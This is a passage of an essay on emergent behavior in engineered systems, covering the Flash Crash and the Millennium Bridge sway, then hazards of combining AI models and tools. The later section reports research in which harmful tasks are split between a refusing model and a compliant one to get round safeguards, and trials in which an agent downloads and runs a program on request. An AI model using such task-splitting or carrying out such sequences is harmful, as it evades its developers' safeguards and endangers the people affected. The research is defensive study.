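Kopetz and colleagues quote a more dramatic account, in which the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. This account seems to include losses from earlier in the day. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, puts the low point at nearly 990 points, or 9.1 percent, below the index's opening level, but the market had already fallen over 4 percent before the crash. A simulation of the crash should therefore reproduce a sudden drop of about half the 1,000 points.

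Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, jointly investigated the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), centers on one large sale of E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a major US stock index. A mutual fund company used a computer program to sell 75,000 of them, worth $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program was set to sell 9 percent of the contracts traded in the previous minute. It had no limit on price or time. A sale of that size would usually have taken about five hours, according to Posner, but this one took 20 minutes.

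The 9 percent rule explains the speed of the sale. For 75,000 contracts to make up 9 percent of trading volume, about 833,000 contracts had to trade in total. That would have taken roughly five hours at 2,800 contracts a minute, and finishing in 20 minutes required an average of nearly 42,000 a minute.

Some of that volume came from high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments. They bought contracts from the program and then rapidly resold them to each other, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). Every resale added to the volume without adding a lasting buyer, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:27, when the decline ended.

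An analyst quoted by WatersTechnology took the report to mean that high-frequency traders were not responsible for the crash. The traders did not start the large sale, but according to the regulators, their trading helped set its pace. Neither the program's rule nor the traders' habit of reselling quickly would have had the same effect alone. The crash was therefore emergent, and a search for a single guilty party will probably miss how it happened.

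### A small market that breaks

A simulation with made-up numbers can show when such a loop runs away. Suppose other people trade 22,000 contracts a minute, and buyers who plan to keep their contracts will take up to 2,000 a minute from the program. The program sells 9 percent of 22,000, or 1,980 a minute, and these buyers take them all.

Suppose other trading rises to 24,000 contracts a minute but the lasting buyers still take only 2,000. The program sells 2,160, and high-frequency traders buy the extra 160. If they resell each contract they hold five times a minute, volume rises by 800 and the program sells 72 more contracts in the next minute. The traders' holdings grow from 160 to 392, then 728, then 1,216, and pass 3,000 in the seventh minute. If the traders will not hold more than that, they stop buying, and the price has to fall until someone else buys.

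The busier market breaks down because the program uses volume to decide how much to sell. The regulators also concluded from May 6 that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market has enough willing buyers. In the example, the loop starts once other trading exceeds about 22,200 contracts a minute (2,000 divided by 0.09). An engineer could have calculated such a threshold before anyone used the program.

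The time of the crash is harder to predict. If the high-frequency traders resell each contract only twice a minute, their holdings pass 3,000 contracts in the ninth minute instead of the seventh. If they will hold only 1,000, they stop buying in the fourth minute with the faster reselling and in the fifth with the slower. Trading firms keep these figures secret, so modelers have to guess them and will get different crash times. In a version with more varied traders, some runs may not crash at all. By Maier's test, the timing is a strong emergent behavior, even though the loop is a simple one.

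### Can anyone reconstruct the crash?

Kopetz and colleagues argue that the Flash Crash is explainable in theory but that nobody can reconstruct it in practice. They say no record gives the precise order of all the relevant events, and analysts lack the specifications of the trading programs and cannot replicate what the human traders did.

The regulators gave a different impression. SEC chair Mary Schapiro praised the staff of both agencies for "reconstructing the events of May 6" and said their report "identifies what happened" (ThinkAdvisor, 2010). According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC had analyzed the price, time and volume of trades in more than 19 billion shares, and the best offers to buy and sell over 7,800 securities on each exchange in every millisecond of the day.

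Even records kept to the millisecond can be too coarse to show which of two events came first, and so which might have caused the other. Kopetz and colleagues note that one electronic trader can make more than 1,000 trades in a second, which is more than one per millisecond. More important, a record of trades shows only what each program did, not what it would have done if prices had been different.

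Whether the crash has been reconstructed therefore depends on what the reconstruction is for. The regulators could describe the course of the afternoon and identify a plausible mechanism. Finding out whether the crash would still have happened if the program had sold half as fast would require rerunning the market with every participant's rules, which the records do not contain. Kopetz and colleagues are right about this second kind of reconstruction, but they go too far if they mean that the crash remained unexplained. Ferris explains in *Emergence as a Subject of Research* that even when investigators can legally force people to hand over records, they can obtain only information that somebody created at the time.

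Before May 6, people could have foreseen that such a crash was possible. A large sale whose speed depended on volume and not on price was an identifiable danger, and the conditions were at least partly predictable. But people had little evidence for estimating how often such a crash would happen. The May 6 sale produced the largest net change in any trader's daily E-Mini position since the beginning of the year, so no sale on that scale had occurred in the previous 85 or so trading days. By the 3/n rule for events not yet observed, this is compatible with anything from none to about nine such sales a year, even if the days were independent, and not every such sale would cause a crash. Nobody could have predicted the particular crash the day before. The fund company knew what it planned to sell but not how other firms' programs would respond, and those firms did not know about the sale.

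### Is strong emergence only ignorance about the parts?

One objection to both cases is that the condition of the trees, the state of the alarm system and the rules of the trading programs were all facts about the parts, and anyone who had them could have predicted more. On this view, the behavior seems to be called "strong emergence" only because nobody had gathered those facts.

For much of the blackout, the objection is correct. FirstEnergy owned the lines, was responsible for the trees near them, and could have tested its monitoring tools. AEP had given it the results of the relevant simulations. The Task Force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. Calling it strongly emergent would excuse the company for not knowing what it could have learned at modest cost.

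The usual reply is that engineers working on a system of systems are again ignorant of its parts, because the parts belong to other people, who may not answer questions and who keep changing them. Suppose an engineer surveys 40 independently run systems, each of which changes once a year on average, at random and without notice. If the survey takes ten days, the chance that none of the systems changes during that time is only about one in three. If each system changes once a month on average, as software often does, the chance is about two in a million, and the simulation will almost certainly be out of date before the engineer starts it.

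This reply only partly succeeds, because most changes do not matter to a given behavior. In the example market, the engineer needs to know how many lasting buyers there are and how fast the program sells, not every line of the traders' software. A contract can also require owners to announce certain changes. But somebody has to know which changes matter. Ferris accepts that full knowledge and enough resources might reveal many emergent effects in advance, but he points out that people cannot know whether they have identified all the relevant factors.

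Even an organization that owns an entire system may not know why it fails. Johnson (2016), in *A General Theory of Emergence in Engineered Systems*, cites a study of high-performance computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which the root causes of 20 to 30 percent of failures remained unknown. He also quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which says that no existing science lets designers predict how a large, complex network will behave before they build it. AEP's forecast doesn't contradict that statement, because the grid already existed and had shown its weakness the previous summer.

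Better information helps with some of the three causes of erratic runs more than others. Someone can sometimes buy, demand or measure the missing data about other owners' systems. Sensitivity to starting conditions is also a problem of missing knowledge, but no practical measurement removes it for long. Better information does not solve the problem of drivers who respond to forecasts. Even a forecaster who knows exactly which 200 of them will stay home will be wrong after announcing either "jam" or "no jam", because the announcement changes what the drivers do. The same forecaster could predict correctly by keeping the forecast secret.

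The objection shows that "strong" is a provisional grade, but engineers can still use it. The grade means that more runs of the present model will not help, and it is more useful if engineers also record which facts are missing, who has them and how long they stay true. FirstEnergy could have found many of its missing facts in its own control room and along its own lines. The company that sold the E-Mini contracts would have needed details of other firms' programs, which those firms had good reason to keep secret and could change overnight.

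## When the model leaves out the cause

Sometimes every simulation run produces the same behavior, but the real system does something else. If that behavior also contradicts what engineers believe about the parts, they were usually wrong about a part or left out something that influences the parts, even though the behavior looks like Maier's spooky emergence.

To find out whether the model describes a part wrongly or omits an interaction, engineers can test each part again under the conditions in which the behavior appeared. If a part no longer matches its description, the description was wrong or held only under other conditions. If every part matches, the engineers should look for a missing interaction. Rushby traces unexpected failures of verified systems to ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do, or of how the components interact. An overlooked requirement cannot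 make a behavior look spooky, though, because it changes only what people count as a failure.

### Why nobody can know that a model is complete

Ferris holds that people cannot know whether they have identified all the relevant factors. In his 2017 conference paper, he explains that a mathematical model can reveal consequences nobody had worked out, but only those of the effects someone put into it. Tests of the real system can reveal a missing factor, but they are expensive, so test standards usually specify a few exact conditions and engineers explore the conditions in between only by simulation. A model can therefore agree with every test and still lack a factor that matters in untested conditions.

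The argument applies to the real booking system, whose hardware and users can do things that are not in the table of 25 states for the two booking processes. It does not apply to a system that people define completely, such as the table itself. It also doesn't excuse every omission, because somebody may well have been able to list the factor that caused the accident, even though nobody can list them all.

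Ferris therefore separates predicting the effects of known interactions, which engineers can model, from predicting new kinds of effects. To predict new kinds, he proposes asking what energy, matter, wealth or information each part of the system could give off or take in. Engineers then look for earlier research on each possible link and do new research where there is none. A system of 20 parts has 380 ordered pairs, and asking about four forms of exchange for each pair makes 1,520 questions. Most have quick answers, but the list covers only parts that someone has thought of, and "energy" alone includes heat, vibration and radio waves.

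### Hidden channels

Many of the interactions missing from a model are what Kopetz and colleagues call hidden channels, which are unrecorded paths of influence that the sender doesn't know about. They often run through a shared physical environment, where one system changes its surroundings and another later senses the change and reacts. For example, the processor on a smart card gives off electromagnetic signals that an attacker can read.

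A hidden channel can create a feedback loop that is in no one's design. Suppose several companies have server rooms around an enclosed courtyard, and each room's cooling unit draws air from the yard and blows warmer air back. For every degree the yard warms, each unit works harder and adds another 0.3 degrees. If the sun warms the yard by one degree, the total rise with *n* units is 1/(1 − 0.3*n*) degrees, which is 1.4 degrees with one unit, 2.5 with two and 10 with three. With four units, every degree of warming adds 1.2 more, so the yard keeps getting hotter until something shuts down.

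Each company could test its own unit and find nothing alarming. The companies don't exchange messages, so a diagram of their data links would show four unconnected systems.

Kopetz and colleagues recommend tracing all the flows at design time, including those through people and the physical environment, and looking for loops and cascades. They admit that this fails where an incomplete interface description hides part of the flow. Engineers can also block channels. Rushby points out that strict separation keeps one program from writing into another's memory, but the first can still affect the second through the physical equipment. His example is Concorde's tires and fuel tanks, which had no designed connection, but in 2000 a burst tire threw debris against a wing and a tank ruptured.

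### The London Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on June 10, 2000. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article by two engineers from the design firm Arup, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. The deck swayed sideways so much that many had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades, though its vertical movements stayed within the range the designers had predicted. The bridge closed two days later.

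Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) explain in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that bridge engineers had paid little attention to sideways loads from walkers. A person's sideways push is about a tenth of the vertical one, and engineers assumed that people walking out of step would have a negligible effect. If 400 people push with random timing, most of the pushes cancel, so their combined push is typically only about 20 times one person's.

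That reasoning works for a deck that stays still, but it leaves out how a moving deck affects the people walking on it. Each walker moves the deck slightly and all the others react to the movement, so the walkers affect one another through the deck. The designers controlled the deck but not the walkers, so the bridge in use is a fair example of the difficulties with systems of systems.

Before the Millennium Bridge opened, people had already recognized that walkers can make a bridge sway, but Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) attributed the sway to a "previously unrecognised" phenomenon two and a half weeks after the opening. A German footbridge swayed strongly under 300 to 400 people in a case reported in 1972, and someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying under demonstrators in 1975. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges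 that walkers have caused to sway, roughly a dozen of them before June 2000. According to Ingenia, few people had published such cases, so practicing engineers did not know about them.

Anyone who had found those reports could therefore have foreseen that the sway was possible, but could not have predicted its conditions with any precision, because Arup found no publication that gave the size of the walkers' force on a moving deck.

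### The critical number of walkers

Arup measured the force that summer, first in laboratories and then with crowds on the bridge. In one test, a growing number of people walked back and forth across the north span at the pace most likely to make it sway. Newland, who advised the bridge's main funder, reports in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the deck's movement increased only slightly until 166 people were walking. The movement then became so violent that the test had to stop. Newland estimates that this span can hold about 700 people.

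The tests showed that the average walker pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving, with a force proportional to its speed. Damping, the friction and other resistance in the bridge, also produces a force proportional to speed but in the opposite direction, so each walker cancels a little of it. A small sway dies out when there are fewer walkers than the critical number, but with more it grows until people can no longer walk normally.

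Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give a formula for the critical number:

N = 4πcfM/(µk)

Here *f* is the number of sways per second, *M* is the mass in kilograms that takes part in the sway, and *c* is the damping as a share of critical damping, the least damping that would stop the deck from swinging back and forth. The product 4πcfM is the strength of the bridge's own damping. The constant *k* is the force per walker for each meter per second of deck speed, which Low and Burnton set at 300 newtons. µ accounts for people near the ends of a span, where the deck moves less, and is 0.5 when walkers are evenly spread and the span sways in a single arc. The denominator is therefore the damping that one average walker cancels.

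*Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) uses a mass of 113,000 kilograms, a frequency of 1.03 sways per second and damping of 0.75 percent. With these figures, the formula gives about 73 walkers, less than half the number in the test. Belykh and colleagues used the same mass but a damping value equivalent to about 2 percent, and the formula then gives about 195.

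The formula can be no more accurate than the damping figure, which Low and Burnton warn designers are unlikely to know with confidence. They also report that even after the crowd passed the critical number, the sway sometimes seemed to need a trigger, possibly wind, to start. A crowd test can therefore give a higher number than the formula even if the damping figure is right.

### The repair

Arup could have made the bridge stiffer so that it swayed too fast for walkers to excite. The frequency of the center span's slowest sideways movement would have had to rise from 0.49 to more than 1.3 cycles per second. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so tripling it requires nine times the stiffness, and the weight of the added structure would have raised that to more than ten times.

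Arup added damping instead, aiming to raise it from typically 1 percent or less to between 15 and 20 percent for sideways movements. In the formula, the limit on walkers is proportional to the damping, so fifteen times the damping would raise the north span's limit from 166 to about 2,500, far more people than fit on it. The repair used 37 fluid-filled dampers and more than 50 movable weights tuned to absorb vibration. Newland reports that when 2,000 people crossed the bridge three times at different speeds on January 30, 2002, the movements were typically less than a sixth of the agreed limits.

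On opening day, an engineer who trusted the design assumptions could have classified the sway as spooky emergence. Once Arup had the measurements and a formula, the same kind of sway was simple emergence for the next footbridge.

### Were the walkers in step?

Arup's engineers thought that some people stepped together by chance and moved the deck a little, that others then found it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, and that their combined pushes made the sway worse. Strogatz and colleagues built a mathematical model of a crowd falling into step and used it to derive a critical crowd size.

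Belykh and colleagues argue that the crowd did not have to be in step. Suppose two people walk as mirror images, one with their weight on the left foot while the other's is on the right. On a still deck, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck shifts left during the step, one person's leg leans more and pushes harder sideways, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. The net push is in the direction the deck is already moving, even though neither person has changed pace.

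Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walkers, adding them to the bridge one at a time. Even walkers who could not adjust their timing made the bridge unstable once they had canceled its damping. Walkers with a strong tendency to fall into step did so only after the sway had begun to grow. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) had concluded that a large sway developed only if walkers locked into the bridge's rhythm. Belykh and colleagues attribute such results to simulations with a fixed crowd size, whereas people joined the crowd test gradually.

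Observations from other bridges support their view. Sensors on the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol recorded two sideways movements at once, and neither matched the crowd's average walking rhythm. The most definitive study of footsteps that Belykh and colleagues found estimated that only 20 percent of a crowd walked in time with the bridge.

The new explanation is probably right about how the sway starts, but it depends on how people keep their balance. In the simulations, walkers who place their feet according to their speed relative to the ground add energy to the sway, while those who use their speed relative to the deck remove it. Experimental evidence that people use their speed relative to the ground is limited. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* (2025) still attributes the London sway to walkers synchronizing their steps with the bridge's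 motion.

The repair works under either explanation, because Arup based it on the measured force. The explanation matters for bridges outside the range of the tests. A designer who believes that walkers must fall into step might consider a bridge that sways 0.4 times per second safe, since hardly anyone would slow their steps by a factor of 2.5 to match it. Belykh and colleagues call this reasoning potentially dangerous, and Arup had already found no lower limit to the frequencies that walkers can excite in its tests. Engineers can therefore have a working formula and be wrong about why it works, and they will find out only when they apply it to a different kind of case.

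### Moving harms from unexpected to expected

Kopetz and colleagues sort emergent behavior into four quadrants, of which unexpected harm is the problematic one. Designers can avoid expected harms by following known rules, so Kopetz and colleagues want engineers to move as many cases as possible from that quadrant to the one for expected harm, as has already happened with deadlock.

Sideways sway took much longer to become an expected harm. After the German report of 1972, a few specialists could expect it, but it remained unexpected to most bridge designers for another 28 years. Those designers needed to hear about the published failure, and they also needed a measurement and a routine check such as Low and Burnton's formula.

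The quadrant also matters for responsibility. Ferris writes that someone who builds a second system of the same kind should reasonably expect the effect that appeared in the first, and that a claimant could argue this in a legal claim. The argument is weaker when the first builder kept the failure quiet.

### A monitor that does not need the explanation

Engineers will fail to anticipate some harms however carefully they search. For safety-critical systems, Kopetz and colleagues therefore propose an independent monitor that compares the system's actual state with its intended state and acts when the two diverge. The monitor does not model how the parts produce the system's state, so it can be much simpler than the system and can detect a failure that nobody has explained. They think such a monitor could have prevented the Flash Crash by halting trading.

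The monitor needs a safe state it can bring the system to. The Millennium Bridge had one, because the sway died down when people stopped walking. But getting everyone off quickly might not have been safe. Belykh and colleagues list a 2010 stampede on a bridge in Cambodia that killed 456 people after the bridge's swaying caused a panic. An airplane can't stop in flight, so its monitor would have to switch to a simpler way of flying that engineers had already tested.

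The deviation must also appear in something the monitor's designers chose to measure. Sensors that recorded only vertical movement would have missed the Millennium Bridge's sideways sway on opening day. A monitor can work without a model of the mechanism, but its designers need some idea of where trouble might appear. Measuring several general quantities, such as movement in every direction, makes them less dependent on guessing correctly, but it also produces more false alarms.

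The north span moved only slightly with fewer than 166 walkers, so even the right sensor may give little warning before the threshold. Engineers could get earlier warning by timing how quickly a small sway dies out, which indicates how much damping remains. Newland explains that the remaining damping falls in proportion to the number of walkers. With a limit of 166, about 70 percent would remain with 50 walkers and 40 percent with 100. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at about 167, so engineers could estimate the limit without putting nearly that many people on the span.

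Finally, there must be enough time to act. With the frequency and damping that Strogatz and colleagues used and a limit of 166 walkers, a small sway doubles about every 14 seconds when 332 people are walking, and grows from one millimeter to five centimeters in about 80 seconds. With 500 people, it doubles about every 7 seconds and takes about 40 seconds to grow that much. A guard with a loudspeaker might stop the crowd in that time. In an electronic market, Kopetz and colleagues say, the monitor would have to act in less than a millisecond, which leaves no time to consult a person first.

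Rushby also suggests monitoring the assumptions the design depends on. For the unrepaired north span, that could have meant counting people and closing the entrance at 100. Such a monitor acts before the harm begins, but only if someone already knows which assumption matters.

### Learning from systems in service

The systems engineer Duane Hybertson, cited by Adcock and colleagues, argues that engineers understand a type of system only after building several and watching them operate. Improving a single design through repeated modeling gives only limited hindsight. If engineers record how each design choice relates to what happens in different environments, they can share what worked as patterns and what failed as "antipatterns", which later designers can use to make predictions.

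The history of footbridges supports Hybertson, but it also shows that the usefulness of experience depends on how well it is recorded. By 2000, engineers had built many footbridges, and about a dozen bridges had swayed under crowds. Designers could not use that experience, because the reports were scattered and contained no measurement of the force.

Arup's engineers warn that a bridge's good performance below the critical number of walkers does not show how it will behave above that number. Years of trouble-free service can therefore mislead, and so can a small trial. If the owners had opened the north span to only 100 people at a time, they could have run it for years without discovering the sway. Finding the threshold requires testing beyond normal use under controlled conditions, as Arup did when it kept adding walkers and was ready to stop.

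This way of learning was acceptable for the Millennium Bridge, which stayed closed for more than a year and a half but did not collapse. It is unacceptable where the first failure could kill thousands of people, and waiting for failures elsewhere only shifts the harm to someone else. Failure-free service also provides evidence slowly. By the 3/n rule, five systems that each run for a year without an accident are still compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 accidents per system per year.

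For such systems, engineers have to learn from near misses, from related systems whose failures do less damage, and from tests that push one part of the system past its limits with the rest disconnected. Each of these leaves out some interactions of the full system. If an intolerable failure still can't be ruled out, and a monitor couldn't bring the system to a safe state in time, engineers have no good grounds for putting it into service.

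## Classifying hazards that come from joining AI models and tools

A language model, a web browser and a payment service may each pass their own safety tests and still be dangerous together. Whoever connects them needs to know what harm the combination can do that no part could do alone, and how much of that harm they can identify in advance. The answer depends partly on who owns the parts.

### When a composite AI system is a system of systems

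Suppose a bank builds an assistant from three of its own AI models. One reads a customer's letter, one looks up the account and one drafts a reply. Each might be useful elsewhere, but the bank runs all three, so it can freeze their versions, inspect their records and test them together before every change. The models lack managerial independence, so by Maier's criteria the assistant is an ordinary system, even if its behavior surprises the bank.

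If the bank rents one of the models from another company and lets the assistant use outside search and payment services, the bank has a system of systems. Its test results then apply only to the versions the other owners were running on the day of the test.

Someone who misuses two companies' models together also creates a system of systems, without asking either company. If one of the models is free to download, the user can run a private copy that changes only when the user changes it. That makes the combination easier to study, but the developer can't withdraw the copy after learning of the hazard.

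### Safe models that are unsafe together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave an early demonstration of such a hazard. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complies but often lacks the skill to carry them out. They split the work so that the capable model received only harmless requests, which meant they did not have to defeat its safeguards. The tasks were to produce hacking scripts, explicit images, code with a deliberate security flaw, and tweets meant to turn simulated users against a politician.

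Each model also tried the tasks alone, both in a single request and with the work divided into several requests, to test whether dividing the work is enough without a second model. For the 300 tasks that called for flawed code, these were the results with Claude 3 Opus, then the strongest model from the AI company Anthropic.

| Weaker model | Best result alone | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
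| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, so if a pair merely had two separate chances at each task, it would do no better than the weaker model alone. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus did far better than that together. Their success is close to a pure case of emergent behavior, since neither model succeeded more than rarely alone. Mistral 7B already succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, so pairing it with Claude 3 Opus roughly doubled an existing hazard.

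Another AI model, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked and whether it contained the flaw, and an AI model also wrote the tasks. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3 to 43 percent.

People could have foreseen this kind of misuse without running any models. Jones and colleagues cite a 2023 argument that some harmful tasks consist entirely of harmless pieces, so no filter on individual answers can prevent them. The success rates were much harder to foresee. Llama 2 13B is larger than Llama 2 7B but did worse in combination, and Mixtral gained nothing from working with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model.

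Safeguarded models can also contribute to harm less directly. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that, in a hazardous field of chemistry, a safeguarded model and an open one together recovered about 40 percent of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*).

A developer's tests go out of date as new models are released, even if the developer changes nothing. If 30 other models are available when a company releases its own, there are 30 pairs to test, and each later release adds another. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

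### Why approving each part is not enough

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no registry can separate safe combinations of agents from unsafe ones by approving each agent separately. For example, suppose tools A1 and B1 each hold half of one password, and tools A2 and B2 each hold half of another. A1 and B2 are harmless together, and so are A2 and B1, so a list that permits every safe pair has to include all four tools. But that list also permits A1 and B1, which together reveal a password.

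The proof rules out an exactly right list but still allows one that is too strict. For example, a registry that banned both B tools would prevent either password from leaking, but it would also ban the harmless pairs.

An alternative is to approve sets of tools. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and by rules for what those capabilities make possible together. One rule might be that a system that can read private files and send data outside can also leak those files. The check starts with a list of the installed tools' capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the resulting capabilities to the list, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the final list includes a forbidden capability, the set of tools is unsafe.

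The check is a small exhaustive search, so a hazard it reveals is simple emergence. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that the two-agent example is deliberately minimal. The check is useful to engineers because it takes little computing time even with many tools and rules.

Joint requirements seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools. That figure doesn't measure how many of the tasks were dangerous, since most joint requirements are harmless, such as needing both flight and hotel prices to find the cheapest trip. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the method, which is a reason to want independent tests of it.

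### A million combinations of twenty tools

Twenty tools form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets of all sizes. At one minute per test, testing every pair would take a little over three hours, and testing every subset would take about two years. A twenty-first tool would double the number of subsets. A faster computer helps only a little, as with the growth of joint states in an exhaustive search.

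Spera's rules make most of this work unnecessary because, in that model, adding a tool can only add capabilities. If one check shows that all twenty tools together reach nothing forbidden, no smaller selection does either. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the skills that people add to AI agents. If a combination is safe, so is each of its parts, but safe parts can still form an unsafe combination.

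If all twenty tools fail the check together, an engineer can remove them one at a time, putting a tool back only if the set becomes safe without it. After twenty more checks, the remaining tools form a smallest dangerous set. There may be other such sets, so the engineer has to break up this one and check again.

The shortcut works for what the tools make possible, but it can fail for what a system actually does. For example, one of the twenty tools might require a person to approve every payment. The full set could then behave well in a test even though the other nineteen tools would behave badly without it. Engineers who observe the full set behaving safely therefore cannot assume that its subsets are safe.

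### What installed skills allow and what the model does

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to ClawHub, a public registry of skills for AI agents. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts, and an agent can use all the skills its owner has installed. Different people write these skills, often without knowing of each other's work.

Wang and colleagues labeled each of 1,520 skills with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or starting programs, and defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Only 651 skills contained no forbidden combination. The program flagged 22.25 percent of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills because the two skills together completed a forbidden combination.

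Eight capabilities allow only 2⁸ = 256 different profiles. However many skills someone installs, the whole set has one of those profiles, and comparing it with ten forbidden combinations takes less than a millisecond. But the labels are crude because a program assigned them by searching for telltale words and code, so a skill that merely mentions sending data could be labeled as having network access.

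To find out how many alarms were real, two AI models and then a person examined 200 cases in which a flagged pair matched a forbidden combination. After weighting by how common each combination was, 18.2 percent were genuine risks, with a 95 percent range of 11.3 to 27.4 percent. Under an assumption about pairs that match several combinations, this suggests that about 4 percent of all pairs are risky, not 22 percent. The sample contained only flagged pairs, so it cannot be used to estimate how many dangerous pairs the program missed.

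A risky pair may never cause harm. Wang and colleagues also directly asked AI models with the relevant skills installed to carry out one forbidden sequence, downloading a program and running it. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the sequence in all 39 trials and completed it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the program but did not run it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

Another experiment kept the request the same and changed only the skills. Compliance was highest, at 17 of 18 trials, with no skills installed. The model and its basic tools were enough to produce the harmful behavior, so in these trials it didn't emerge from the pair of skills. The skills would matter more for an agent without such tools. The capability check identifies what an agent could do, but finding out whether it will do it requires trials with the particular model.

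### Thirty-two steps in a row

Many hazardous tasks require a long series of steps, and small differences in reliability at each step greatly change the chance of completing them all. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For 32 steps, a reliability of 96.3 percent gives 0.963³² = 30 percent, while 98.4 percent gives 0.984³² = 60 percent, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the chance of completion.

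The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test with 32 steps. It is a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and no earlier model had done so. A newer checkpoint, meaning a later version of the same model, succeeded in 6 of 10, as reported in May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

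The match with 30 and 60 percent is no evidence for the formula, because some value of p will fit any given completion rate. Average progress is a slightly better test. If each step succeeded independently 96.3 percent of the time, the April model should have completed about 18 steps on average. It completed 22, but with only ten attempts, chance could account for the difference.

They are also too few to measure the improvement well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 percent. If the true rate had been 45 percent both times, the two results would still have differed by three or more about a quarter of the time. However, the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely because no model had completed that network before.

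Treating steps as independent describes many tasks poorly, since one difficult step can matter more than all the others. A model that always succeeds at 31 steps and has a 30 percent chance at the last one also completes 30 percent of its attempts. Doubling the task to 64 steps would lower the completion rate to 9 percent if all the steps were equally hard, but would leave it at 30 percent if the added steps were all easy and the single obstacle remained. A model may also notice and correct a mistake, which the formula doesn't allow for.

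Earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a simple plan and all the information they needed, and asked them to keep a running total of numbers. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a perfect record fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

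Sinha and colleagues inserted false answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the more they inserted, the lower the model's accuracy was at turn 100. The same happened with larger models. Models that reason at length before they answer largely avoided the problem, so a per-step figure from one kind of model may not apply to another.

### Do failures become rarer during a long task?

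Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time should be about one third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. The research organization METR found a larger difference in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80 percent lengths were one sixth to one quarter of the 50 percent lengths.

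Ord withdrew his hypothesis after another researcher, Gus Hamilton, fitted a more flexible curve. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that failure becomes less likely as an agent gets further into a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1 percent chance of failure at every step and the other half have a 20 percent chance. The average chance of failure at the first step is 10.5 percent. After ten steps, agents have failed most of the hard tasks, and the average for the remaining tasks is only about 3 percent, although the chance of failure has not changed in any task.

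Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao cites a finding that all of a model's attempts at a METR task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, whereas independent attempts would do so in about 60 percent. Zhao's own analysis gives some evidence against a falling failure rate for five leading models in an older METR data set. For a newer data set, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

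A chain calculation is therefore useful for showing how sensitive a long task is to small improvements, but it can't reliably predict how an untested task will turn out from the reliability of single steps.

### Sudden abilities and the effect of scale

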